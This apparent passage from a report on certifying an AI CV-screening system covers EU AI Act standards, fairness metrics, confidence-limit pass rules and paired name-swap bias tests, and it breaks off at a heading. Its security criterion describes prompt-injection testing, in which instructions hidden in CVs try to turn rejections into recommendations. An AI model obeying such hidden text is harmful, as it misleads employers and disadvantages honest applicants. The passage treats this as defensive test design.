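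The Commission then checks whether the standard satisfies the law and the request. Bisconti and Galisai describe outside consultants who examine the annex, but the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it would rely on its own staff for the AI standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts as a trial run. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

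The presumption spares a provider from defending its own method in detail, and the provider doesn't need a certificate to rely on it. Bisconti and Galisai stress that the provider must still comply and that only the burden of evidence shifts. The recitals in the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limit the presumption to the requirements the cited standard covers.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. It was the first AI Act standard to reach this stage. In December 2026 the vendor of the CV-screening system can therefore gain a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for its handling of bias or its cybersecurity. EN 304 223 does not provide a presumption for either, because it is a European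 standard but is not harmonised under the AI Act.

### Why the European standards ran late

According to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for prEN 18282, the committee was due to submit the draft for public enquiry by 27 August 2025 but did so on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late.

Several causes probably contributed. The Commission made its first request in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, so the committee began writing standards for a law that was still changing. The Commission replaced that request with an amended one in 2025. The committee also had to write its own quality management standard because of the mismatch with ISO/IEC 42001.

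Bisconti and Galisai point out that standardisation relies on stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, and that AI has few such methods because its outputs vary and its measures are immature. Because bias depends on context, they call for tests built around scenarios instead of a single score. Such tests are hard to describe precisely enough for two laboratories to agree on the results while still leaving room for new attacks.

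Reaching consensus on a standard also takes time. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that draft EN 18286 did not win enough approval in its first public enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026.

CEN and CENELEC had already taken unusual steps to save time. On 30 September 2025 they stopped registering proposals for new AI standards that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* reports that two weeks later their technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The boards also let drafts that passed their enquiry skip the second vote, aiming to have the standards ready by the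 last quarter of 2026.

If the committee skips the vote, it deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. A national body could therefore point out a mistake and still see it in the published text, although the Commission could refuse to cite the standard.

The measures have produced mixed results. EN 18286 was published less than six months after its failed enquiry, but the bias draft went out for public comment only in October 2026, and the catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date for the security standard. If the committee keeps to that date, the vendor of the CV-screening system will have less than 11 months to apply the standard before the high-risk requirements take effect. The Commission must also cite the standard within that time if the vendor is to rely on the presumption of conformity when the requirements take effect.

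### The dispute over who writes the standards

These committees decide much of what compliance will mean in practice, and outsiders can't easily find out who sits on them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21. In July, before it had an answer, the group complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission replied in August that it held no documents with that information.

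The group bases its legal argument on the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, which it cites to argue that harmonised standards are part of EU law. It concludes that the public should be able to see who drafts the standards and which clients the consultants among the drafters represent, and to read the minutes. The group also argues that a few large companies dominate the work.

The Ombudsman (Anjinho, 2025) opened an inquiry in September and asked to inspect the European Commission's documents. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and review the results. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21, and the standards bodies must report every six months on how they involve small companies and civil society. But the Commission described standardisation as private, market-driven and based on consensus, and said it had no power to interfere in technical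 content that meets the legal conditions. CEN-CENELEC maintain that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation, including academics, small firms and non-governmental organisations.

Both positions can be true, because a committee can have many kinds of member and still depend on companies that can pay staff to attend every meeting. Without a public list of affiliations, outsiders cannot test the claim that large companies dominate.

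The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission, according to the office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). But the Ombudsman evidently agreed that there was something to improve, because two days later the office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), asking the Commission to ensure more openness from the standards organisations.

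### From a clause to a pass mark

A scheme owner can turn a clause into a criterion in six steps. The table shows this for one bias clause and one security clause, using invented figures for the CV-screening system.

| Step | Bias | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Choose and justify a measure for each group at risk, and fix the tolerance before testing (draft prEN 18283) | Design and implement the system to withstand adversarial attacks (EN 304 223) |
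| Testable claim | Release 4.2 recommends women and men with comparable qualifications at similar rates | An instruction hidden in a CV does not turn a rejection into a recommendation |
| Measure | Impact ratio | Attack success rate |
| Threshold | At least 0.80 | Below 1%, and no wording that works on more than 5 of 50 further CVs |
| Sample | 4,000 women and 4,000 men for each of three occupations in each of two languages | 600 varied attempts, using CVs that lack a compulsory qualification |
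| Decision rule | Pass if the lower 95% confidence limit is at least 0.80 in all six combinations | Pass if the upper 95% confidence limit is below 1% and no wording breaks the 5-in-50 limit |

The requirements are too general to test as written. No laboratory can test whether a system "withstands attacks", because the possible attacks are endless. The testable claim narrows the requirement to something a test result could contradict, and the scope statement supplies the details. The certificate should state the claim so that an employer doesn't think the system was certified against the whole requirement.

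Whether a tool passes can depend on the measure chosen. Napolitano gives an example with two groups of 100 applicants, one with 50 qualified people and the other with 20. A tool that finds 80% of the qualified people in each group recommends 40 and 16. It treats qualified applicants equally, but if it recommends nobody else, its impact ratio is only 0.40. The test of the CV-screening system avoids this conflict because the women and men in the sample have comparable qualifications. For the same reason, the result doesn't predict the ratio among an employer's real applicants.

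Neither threshold comes from a standard. The 0.80 follows a rule of thumb in American employment practice, and the 1% is a judgement about how much manipulation an employer could tolerate. The draft prEN 18283 would let the vendor set the tolerance, but in this scheme the owner sets it, so every vendor faces the same one.

The sample has to be large because selection rates vary by chance. Suppose the laboratory tests 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the system recommends 260 of the women and 300 of the men. The impact ratio is 0.87, comfortably above the threshold. To find the lower confidence limit, the laboratory first calculates the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

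√(0.74/260 + 0.70/300) = 0.072

Each fraction is the share of a group that the system did not recommend, divided by the number it did recommend. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.867 × e<sup>−1.645 × 0.072</sup>, or about 0.77. The true ratio could plausibly be below 0.80, so the system does not pass. With 4,000 women and 4,000 men and the same selection rates, the limit rises to 0.82 and the system passes.

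A larger sample also makes a good product less likely to fail by chance. With 1,000 people in each group, a system with a true ratio of 0.95 in all six combinations and a selection rate of 30% for men has about an 80% chance of passing any one combination, but only about a 25% chance of passing all six. With 4,000 people in each group, it would almost always pass.

The decision rule also determines whether inconclusive data count for or against the vendor. If a system failed only when the data proved a ratio below 0.80, a vendor would benefit from supplying as few CVs as possible. According to Napolitano, the draft prEN 18283 is stricter and requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable.

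For the security clause, the laboratory uses CVs that lack a compulsory qualification, such as a nursing licence, because the system should reject them every time. It also runs each CV with a harmless sentence hidden in the same place as the attack, to separate successful attacks from random changes in the output. If none of 600 attacks succeeds, the upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 0.5%. One success raises it to 0.8%, and two raise it to just over 1%, so the system fails if more than one attack succeeds.

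That calculation assumes the attempts are a random sample of what applicants would try, but the testers choose them, and a better team might do much more damage. A system can also have a low average attack success rate and still be vulnerable to one reliable attack. Suppose one of 600 attempts succeeds, and the laboratory then finds that the same wording works on 30 of 50 other CVs. The attack success rate in the main test is still below the limit, but any applicant who learned the wording would probably get an interview, so the system fails under the second part of the rule.

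The scheme owner has to write all of this down before the first test. It also has to stop the vendor from adjusting the system to the test CVs and retaking the test with the same CVs. When the final version of prEN 18283 is published, the owner will need to check the bias criterion against it.

### The argument over fixed thresholds

Supporters of fixed numbers want certificates that buyers can compare. If one vendor sets its tolerance at 0.80 and another at 0.65, both could pass, and an employer who saw only the certificates would think the products equally fair. Fixed numbers are also easier to enforce. An authority can show that 0.74 is below 0.80, but without a fixed limit it has to argue that the vendor's justification was inadequate. An externally set limit also stops a vendor from deciding after the test that a poor result is acceptable, as happened with the emotion recognition system's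 accuracy for people over 70. Requiring vendors to set their own tolerances before testing, as prEN 18283 does, solves only this last problem.

The main objection to numeric thresholds is that the right number depends on the use. Bisconti and Galisai observe that a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so a general AI standard can't set meaningful limits for every sector. They propose that general standards define the methods and that a separate profile for each sector set the thresholds. This answers much of the objection, since a profile for hiring software could contain a minimum impact ratio without affecting hospitals. Countries would still differ, so a ratio that satisfies an American rule of thumb might not satisfy a European court.

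Vendors can also game a fixed limit. If the CV-screening system recommends 936 of 4,000 women and 1,200 of 4,000 men, its ratio is 0.78. The vendor could raise it to 0.80 by recommending 24 more women at random, without finding out why the model undervalues women's experience. In a security test, the vendor could block the exact wordings on a published list of attacks. A scheme can make this harder by keeping its test material secret, but then other laboratories can't check the result. Bisconti and Galisai also suggest refreshing attack collections regularly. Removing fixed limits wouldn't prevent gaming, because vendors could then choose whichever measure makes their product look best.

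The objection about values is harder to answer. Setting a minimum of 0.80 means deciding how much inequality a society will tolerate, and engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to decide that. *Standardised bias?* raises this problem of legitimacy, and the dispute over JTC 21's membership makes it worse. If the standard leaves the number out, though, the vendor makes the value judgement instead. Napolitano points out that only providers and authorities would see the bias profile, so a rejected applicant could not find out which idea of fairness the vendor had chosen.

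It seems better for standards committees to specify how to measure an impact ratio or an attack success rate, which is a technical question, and for a legislature or regulator to set the limit for hiring after a public debate. Until that limit is set, the owner of a scheme for the CV-screening system has to choose its own limits and publish its reasons. It should also print the measured values on the certificate, so that an employer with a stricter policy can apply its own limit.

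## Testing a decision system for bias with outcome data

The bias criterion in the scheme for the CV-screening system uses a prepared sample in which women and men have comparable qualifications. An assessor can also examine outcome data, which are records of what the system recommended for real applicants and, if someone has checked, which of them were qualified. These data are closer to what an employer will experience but harder to interpret, because the qualifications of real applicants may differ between groups.

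The assessor chooses the groups, finds out who belongs to them and collects the decisions. It then computes the measures, estimates their uncertainty and looks for the causes of any differences between the groups.

### Choosing groups and identifying their members

The assessor should test intersections of the characteristics listed in the scope statement (sex, ethnic group, age band and disability) as well as each one alone, because testing each characteristic alone can miss a disparity that affects a group such as Black women. Suppose the system recommends 36 of 100 white women, 36 of 100 Black men, 24 of 100 white men and 24 of 100 Black women. The selection rate is 30% for women, men, white applicants and Black applicants, but Black women are recommended two-thirds as often as white women or Black men.

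Intersections also make groups smaller, and auditors may be tempted to leave small groups out. In audits under New York City's Local Law 144, the city lets them leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that auditors do so on the grounds that the numbers are too small to analyse. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells bias audits, and they collected published audits while building software to automate auditing. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders make up well under 0.1% of the city's population. People of two or more races make up about 3.4%, but counted separately, the women and men in this group each fall below 2%.

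Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop the exemption. A percentage is a poor cut-off because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of people in the group. A group that makes up 1.8% of 50,000 applicants has 900 members, enough for a useful estimate, while 5% of 200 applicants is only ten people. It would be better to report every group's numbers with an uncertainty interval, and to withhold them only if they could identify someone.

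The best way to learn which groups applicants belong to is usually to ask them in a voluntary question. The employer should store the answers separately from the CVs so that neither the system nor the recruiters see them. In the EU, the vendor must also meet the AI Act's conditions for using sensitive data to detect bias.

Many applicants don't say which group they belong to. An assessor can estimate this, for example from names and addresses, but errors in the estimates tend to make a real difference look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, an impact ratio of 0.75, and 15% of the people assigned to each group belong to the other one. If the errors are unrelated to the recommendations, the measured rates are 28.9% and 23.6%, and the ratio rises to 0.82. An estimate of someone's ethnic origin is probably sensitive data too, so estimating doesn't avoid the legal conditions.

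### Collecting the decisions

For each application, the assessor needs the date, the position, the software version, the score, the recommendation and a code that links repeat applications by the same person. Without the version, results from release 4.1 could end up in a certificate for release 4.2.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that Local Law 144 doesn't specify where the data must come from or what period they must cover. The population breakdowns in some published audits led them to suspect that the data came from outside New York. They recommend using only the last 12 months of data from hiring relevant to the city.

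They also point out that auditors depend on data supplied by the company under audit. They suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small share of audited systems, running each one with its developers and auditors. A laboratory could similarly check the CV-screening system by running a random sample of stored CVs through release 4.2 and comparing the results with the vendor's log.

The assessor should collect the recruiters' decisions too. Suppose the system recommends 120 of 400 applicants in one group and 45 of 200 in another, which gives an impact ratio of 0.75. If recruiters then interview 108 of the 120 and 36 of the 45, the ratio falls to 0.67 for interviews. The certificate covers the system, but an employer needs to know about both stages.

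Some measures also require a judgement about who was qualified. Employers can judge this from job performance only for the applicants they hired. One option is to have experienced recruiters grade a random sample of all the CVs without seeing the system's recommendations or the applicants' groups. Their grades may still be biased, which can change the result considerably.

### The measures

Suppose 600 people apply for office jobs through the CV-screening system, 400 from group A and 200 from group B. A panel of recruiters judges 120 of the group A applicants and 45 of the group B applicants to be qualified. The system recommends 120 people from group A, of whom 96 are qualified, and 45 from group B, of whom 36 are qualified.

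| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Qualified applicants ÷ all applicants | 30% | 22.5% |
| Selection rate | Recommended applicants ÷ all applicants | 30% | 22.5% |
| True positive rate | Qualified and recommended ÷ all qualified | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | Unqualified but recommended ÷ all unqualified | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Precision | Qualified and recommended ÷ all recommended | 80% | 80% |

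The impact ratio for group B is 22.5 ÷ 30, or 0.75. Qualified applicants are equally likely to be recommended in either group, and recommendations are equally reliable for both. Unqualified applicants are somewhat more likely to be recommended in group A.

Calibration is a related measure for systems that produce a score. If the CV-screening system gives applicants a 70% probability of being qualified, about 70% of them should turn out to be qualified, and this should hold in each group and at every score. Calibrated scores don't guarantee equal precision across groups. Suppose every recommended applicant scores either 90% or 60%. If two-thirds of those in group A score 90% but only one-third of those in group B do, precision is 80% in group A and 70% in group B, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

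### Why the measures can't all be equal

The differences in the table follow from the base rates. In any group, the share of applicants who are both qualified and recommended equals the base rate times the true positive rate. It also equals the selection rate times precision. Therefore:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate ÷ precision

If the true positive rate and precision are the same in both groups, they cancel out when the assessor divides one selection rate by the other. The impact ratio is then the ratio of the base rates, 0.225 ÷ 0.30, or 0.75.

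The false positive rate follows in a similar way. At 80% precision, there is one unqualified person for every four qualified people among those recommended. Writing p for the base rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

This gives 0.30/0.70 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 8.6%, for group A and 0.225/0.775 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 5.8%, for group B. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the system never recommends an unqualified applicant. In that case both false positive rates are zero, but the selection rates still differ.

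*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants and found that both claims were correct. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates. The same pattern puts different people at a disadvantage in hiring, because a false positive harms a defendant but usually benefits an unqualified applicant.

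Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect: calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups.

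Algebra shows why. Let y be the average score of qualified applicants and x the average score of unqualified applicants, with both averages the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). In the example, x must equal 0.43 × (1 − y) for group A and 0.29 × (1 − y) for group B. Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, so the system must give every qualified applicant a 1 and every unqualified applicant a 0.

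Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Neither a better algorithm nor a human recruiter can avoid the conflict, because the proof applies to scores from any source.

A vendor can still choose which measure to equalise, but doing so makes the others somewhat worse. To match group A's selection rate, the CV-screening system would have to recommend 60 people from group B. Only 45 are qualified, so precision for that group couldn't exceed 75% even if the system recommended all 45. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment, where a law or policy may require them, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

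These proofs take the base rates as given, but in hiring they may be wrong. Suppose the panel undervalued foreign degrees and overlooked 15 qualified people in group B, none of whom the system recommended. Group B then has 60 qualified applicants, which gives it the same 30% base rate as group A, and its true positive rate falls from 80% to 60%. An assessor who trusted the panel would have concluded that qualified people in both groups had the same chance of being recommended.

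The impact ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to decide who is qualified. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino understand why Local Law 144 relies on it for this reason, but they consider it misleading on its own, because equal selection rates don't show that a system judges qualifications accurately. A system that recommended people at random would have an impact ratio close to 1. They also object that auditors look only at the model, although decisions before and after it affect who gets the job. Their company sells the broader audits they recommend, but the arithmetic supports their main point. For the CV-screening system, the assessor should report the impact ratio, the true positive rates and precision together, and explain how the panel decided who was qualified.

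### The four-fifths rule and what an assessor may conclude

The usual American threshold for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, so it provides no threshold for age or disability.

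Group B's ratio of 0.75 is below four-fifths, but with only 600 applicants, chance could account for much of the gap. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(0.775/45 + 0.70/120), or 0.152. Dividing and multiplying 0.75 by e<sup>1.96 × 0.152</sup> gives a 95% interval from 0.56 to 1.01. If the system had recommended three more people from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

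For this reason, analysts often combine the rule with a significance test. In a common version, they find adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.80 and a test of the difference in selection rates gives a z-score of at least 1.96. The difference here is 7.5 percentage points with a standard error of 3.87 points, so the z-score is 1.94, which is just below the cutoff for adverse impact.

An assessor may therefore report that the system recommended group B at three-quarters of group A's rate and that the data are compatible with anything from a severe difference to none, but not that the system is free of bias. The equal true positive rates are also weak evidence, because with only 45 qualified applicants in group B, the underlying rates could plausibly differ by almost 14 percentage points in either direction.

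With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 0.68 and 0.82 and the z-score rises to 6.1. The assessor can now conclude that the difference is real, and the system meets both parts of the test for adverse impact. But the significance test only shows that the ratio is different from 1, and the interval still includes 0.80, so the assessor can't rule out a true ratio slightly above the threshold.

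An investigator would not have found adverse impact among the 600 applicants, but a certifier applying the scheme's rule on the lower confidence limit would have refused a certificate at either sample size. The certifier's approach seems right for a voluntary certificate, because the vendor is asking others to rely on a claim about its product. An investigator has more reason to require evidence of a difference between groups before accusing an employer.

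Neither sample shows that anyone broke the law. Under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, an employer can defend a practice that causes a disparity by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can then point to an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. The counts in the table provide no evidence about whether the practice is justified or whether such an alternative exists.

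### The rule's uncertain future

The 1978 guidelines may not last much longer. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department announced that its lawyers had found them unconstitutional. The lawyers explain their reasoning in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an Office of Legal Counsel opinion written for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal employment discrimination laws. They argue that nearly every hiring process affects groups unequally, so liability based on effects alone pushes employers to protect themselves by making decisions by race. They would treat a disparity as unlawful only if it reflected a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

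The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White candidates had done better on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a lawsuit. The Court held that discarding them was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using them.

Support for the opposing view goes back at least to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress added this kind of liability to the statute in 1991. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't change the statute or end claims brought by private individuals or under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

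The EEOC now plans to withdraw its part of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines, and that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

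The withdrawal would not stop the scheme for the CV-screening system from using 0.80, because the scheme's owner chose that number itself. New York City's audit requirement is also separate from the federal guidelines. Losing data could be the bigger problem for assessors. The employers' association ASE explains in *What's New at the EEOC* that employers must currently keep records good enough to assess the impact of their selection procedures, and that the EEOC proposes to drop this duty too. A scheme that relies on outcome data should therefore require these records by contract.

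### Why pooling positions can hide adverse impact

A vendor with many customers can easily get a large sample by pooling all their applicants. Suppose the CV-screening system produces these results for nursing and engineering posts.

| Posts | Men recommended | Women recommended | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Engineering | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
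| Both | 120 of 400 (30%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 1.25 |

Women do worse than men in both occupations, but the pooled figures make them look favoured. This happens because most of the women applied for nursing posts, where the system recommends a larger share of applicants of either sex. Pooling can also create an apparent difference where none exists within any position.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in real decisions. It uses data from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants through online games. The data cover nearly 4.2 million applications from almost 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, planning ability and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a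 model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The study counts a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

Researchers from pymetrics had already published pooled results showing no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data, then tested each position separately because the federal guidelines apply job by job. They included a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and counted adverse impact when the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant.

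With hundreds of positions, some will be flagged by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. The pooled ratios below follow from their selection rates.

| Applicants | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
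|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. The researchers note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, since an agency can investigate a single employer. If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have received recommendations.

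Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. The ratio fell below 0.80 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Only 18 positions showed adverse impact by sex alone, 17 against women and one against men. Of the positions tested, 8.5% showed adverse impact against Black women, but those positions received 44% of Black women's applications.

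The flagged positions received a disproportionate share of applications, perhaps partly because differences are easier to detect with more applicants. A ratio of 0.75 can be statistically significant for a position with thousands of applicants but usually isn't for one with 40. Some of the small positions that passed may therefore have differences that the test couldn't detect.

Missing data are another reason for caution. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could collect it. The researchers didn't try to estimate the missing values. They expect their figures to understate the number of people affected, since they left out affected applicants who didn't report their race and positions with too few reports. This is reasonable, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if applicants who reported their race did better or worse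 than those who didn't.

The researchers had no independent measure of who was qualified, so they couldn't compare true positive rates or precision. They also couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with less adverse impact, or how each employer used the recommendations. Results from games may not carry over to software that reads CVs. Still, the study is strong evidence that an acceptable pooled ratio is a poor guide to individual jobs, even when the vendor tries to remove bias from every model, as pymetrics did.

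Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact by position, and observe that New York City's example calculation appears to merge data across positions and employers. For the CV-screening system, the assessor could test every position with enough applicants, correct for the number of tests, and calculate a weighted average of the ratios within positions. The average uses data from small positions without pooling selection rates across positions. In the nursing and engineering example, it would be 0.75. But differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so the assessor should also publish the spread of ratios.

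In the same data, 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent. No comparison between groups would detect this harm. Some employers used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by any other employer using it while their game results remained valid. The researchers also analysed an earlier experiment that sent fictitious CVs to 108 large American companies, and found that complete rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. A certifier that examines one employer at a time would miss repeated rejections of the same person, but it could ask a vendor with many customers how often its system rejects someone everywhere they apply.

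### Looking for causes

After finding a difference, the assessor can trace the applications through the system. For the CV-screening system, this means checking whether the text extractor read each CV correctly, how the model scored it, and whether the applicant fell just below the cut-off. The quickest way to find a fault is often to compare the qualified applicants the system missed with those it recommended.

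In the example of 600 applicants, the system missed 24 qualified people in group A and nine in group B. Suppose it missed four of them in each group because the extractor garbled their two-column CVs. The fault then accounts for a sixth of the misses in group A but almost half of those in group B. If the vendor repairs it and the system recommends all eight people, the selection rates rise to 31% in group A and 24.5% in group B, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.79. Most of the gap between the groups remains and needs another explanation.

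The job requirements might explain the gap. If the employer asks for five years of continuous experience, applicants who took time off to care for children will score lower, and more of them may be women. The assessor can recalculate the ratio among applicants who meet the requirement. If the gap disappears, the requirement probably accounts for it, and the employer has to consider whether the job needs continuous experience. The assessor shouldn't treat the gap as justified just because the requirement explains it, since adjusting for an unfair requirement would remove the evidence of bias from the results.

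Even a careful comparison of this kind can mislead, because real applicants differ in many ways. If people with foreign-sounding names also tend to use different CV templates, the tester may not be able to tell from outcome data whether the model responds to the name or the template. To find out, the tester has to run the same CV again with only the name changed.

The cause also affects which remedies are legally safe. A vendor could raise the impact ratio by giving group B a lower cut-off, but in the United States this would treat applicants differently by race or sex, which Title VII generally forbids. Repairing the extractor or dropping an unnecessary requirement changes the process for everyone. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so a vendor should document the fault it found and why the repair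 makes the assessments more accurate.

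## Testing language models and agents for bias with changed inputs

There are no outcome data to analyse before the CV-screening system is released, because no employer has used it yet. Even after release, a table of recommendations can miss bias in what the system writes and does. Suppose it recommends two applicants but describes one as "a natural leader" and the other as "supportive". The table shows no difference, but a recruiter who reads the descriptions may prefer the first applicant. An agent that writes to applicants could also offer some of them later interviews or ask some for extra documents.

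A tester can look for these differences by giving the system the same CV twice with only the name changed. This is called a paired or counterfactual test. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious applications to real employers and counting the replies.

### How the paired test works

The tester first collects CVs for every occupation and language in scope. Many should be borderline, because a name is unlikely to change the result for someone far above or below the cut-off. The tester then makes a version of each CV for each group, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. The system processes every version separately, with the settings and job description it would have in real use, and the tester compares the recommendations, text and actions between versions of the same CV.

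The tester also has to run identical CVs more than once, to see how often the recommendation changes by chance. If the recommendation changes in 5% of pairs when the name changes and in 4% when nothing changes, most of the changes are probably random. Random changes should favour each name about equally often, so a lopsided split is better evidence of bias than the number of changes. The tester should average repeated runs of the same CV before comparing CVs, because twenty runs of one CV only show how the system treats that CV.

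Tests that compare several groups also need to allow for the wider gaps that chance produces among more scores. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) prove that when six scores vary only by chance, the gap between the highest and lowest is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two such scores. In an earlier draft, they had compared a six-group gap with the difference between two repeated runs and mistook the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias.

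A paired test detects only reactions to the signal that the tester changes. If the CV-screening system penalises career breaks, two versions of a CV with the same break will get the same result, even if the penalty excludes more women than men. The vendor still needs outcome data once employers start using the system.

### A worked example

Suppose the laboratory tests 1,000 pairs of CVs and gets these results.

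| | Interview under the second name | No interview under the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Interview under the first name | 260 | 40 |
| No interview under the first name | 20 | 680 |

The system recommends 300 of the CVs with first-group names and 280 of those with second-group names. The impact ratio is 280 ÷ 300, or 0.93, which passes the four-fifths rule.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 60 pairs in which the recommendations differ. If the names had no effect, each group would be expected to win about 30 of them. The test statistic is:

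(40 − 20)² ÷ (40 + 20) = 6.7

Chance alone would produce a chi-squared value at least this large about 1% of the time, so p is about 0.01. Some testers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which lowers the statistic to 6.0 and leaves p at about 0.01.

The difference in selection rates is small by the four-fifths rule, the usual American rule of thumb for impact ratios, but the McNemar result shows that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Since only the names changed, they are the likely cause. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its system passes the four-fifths rule even though the system rejects some people because of their names, which could breach Title VII.

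The pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the laboratory treated the same results as coming from 2,000 unrelated CVs, p would be about 0.32 and it would probably conclude there was no difference.

The p-value doesn't show whether a difference is large enough to matter, though. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs each in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. With that many pairs, even a gap of 0.37 percentage points had a p-value below 0.05 before correction for the number of models. A test with only 100 pairs would usually miss a two-point gap like the one in the example. A scheme should therefore set a maximum gap in advance and require the whole confidence interval to fall within it. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the system would fail a three-point limit.

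The test also has to detect bias in both directions. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023 in that study, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points. Every later model either showed no clear difference or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points.

### Comparing text and actions

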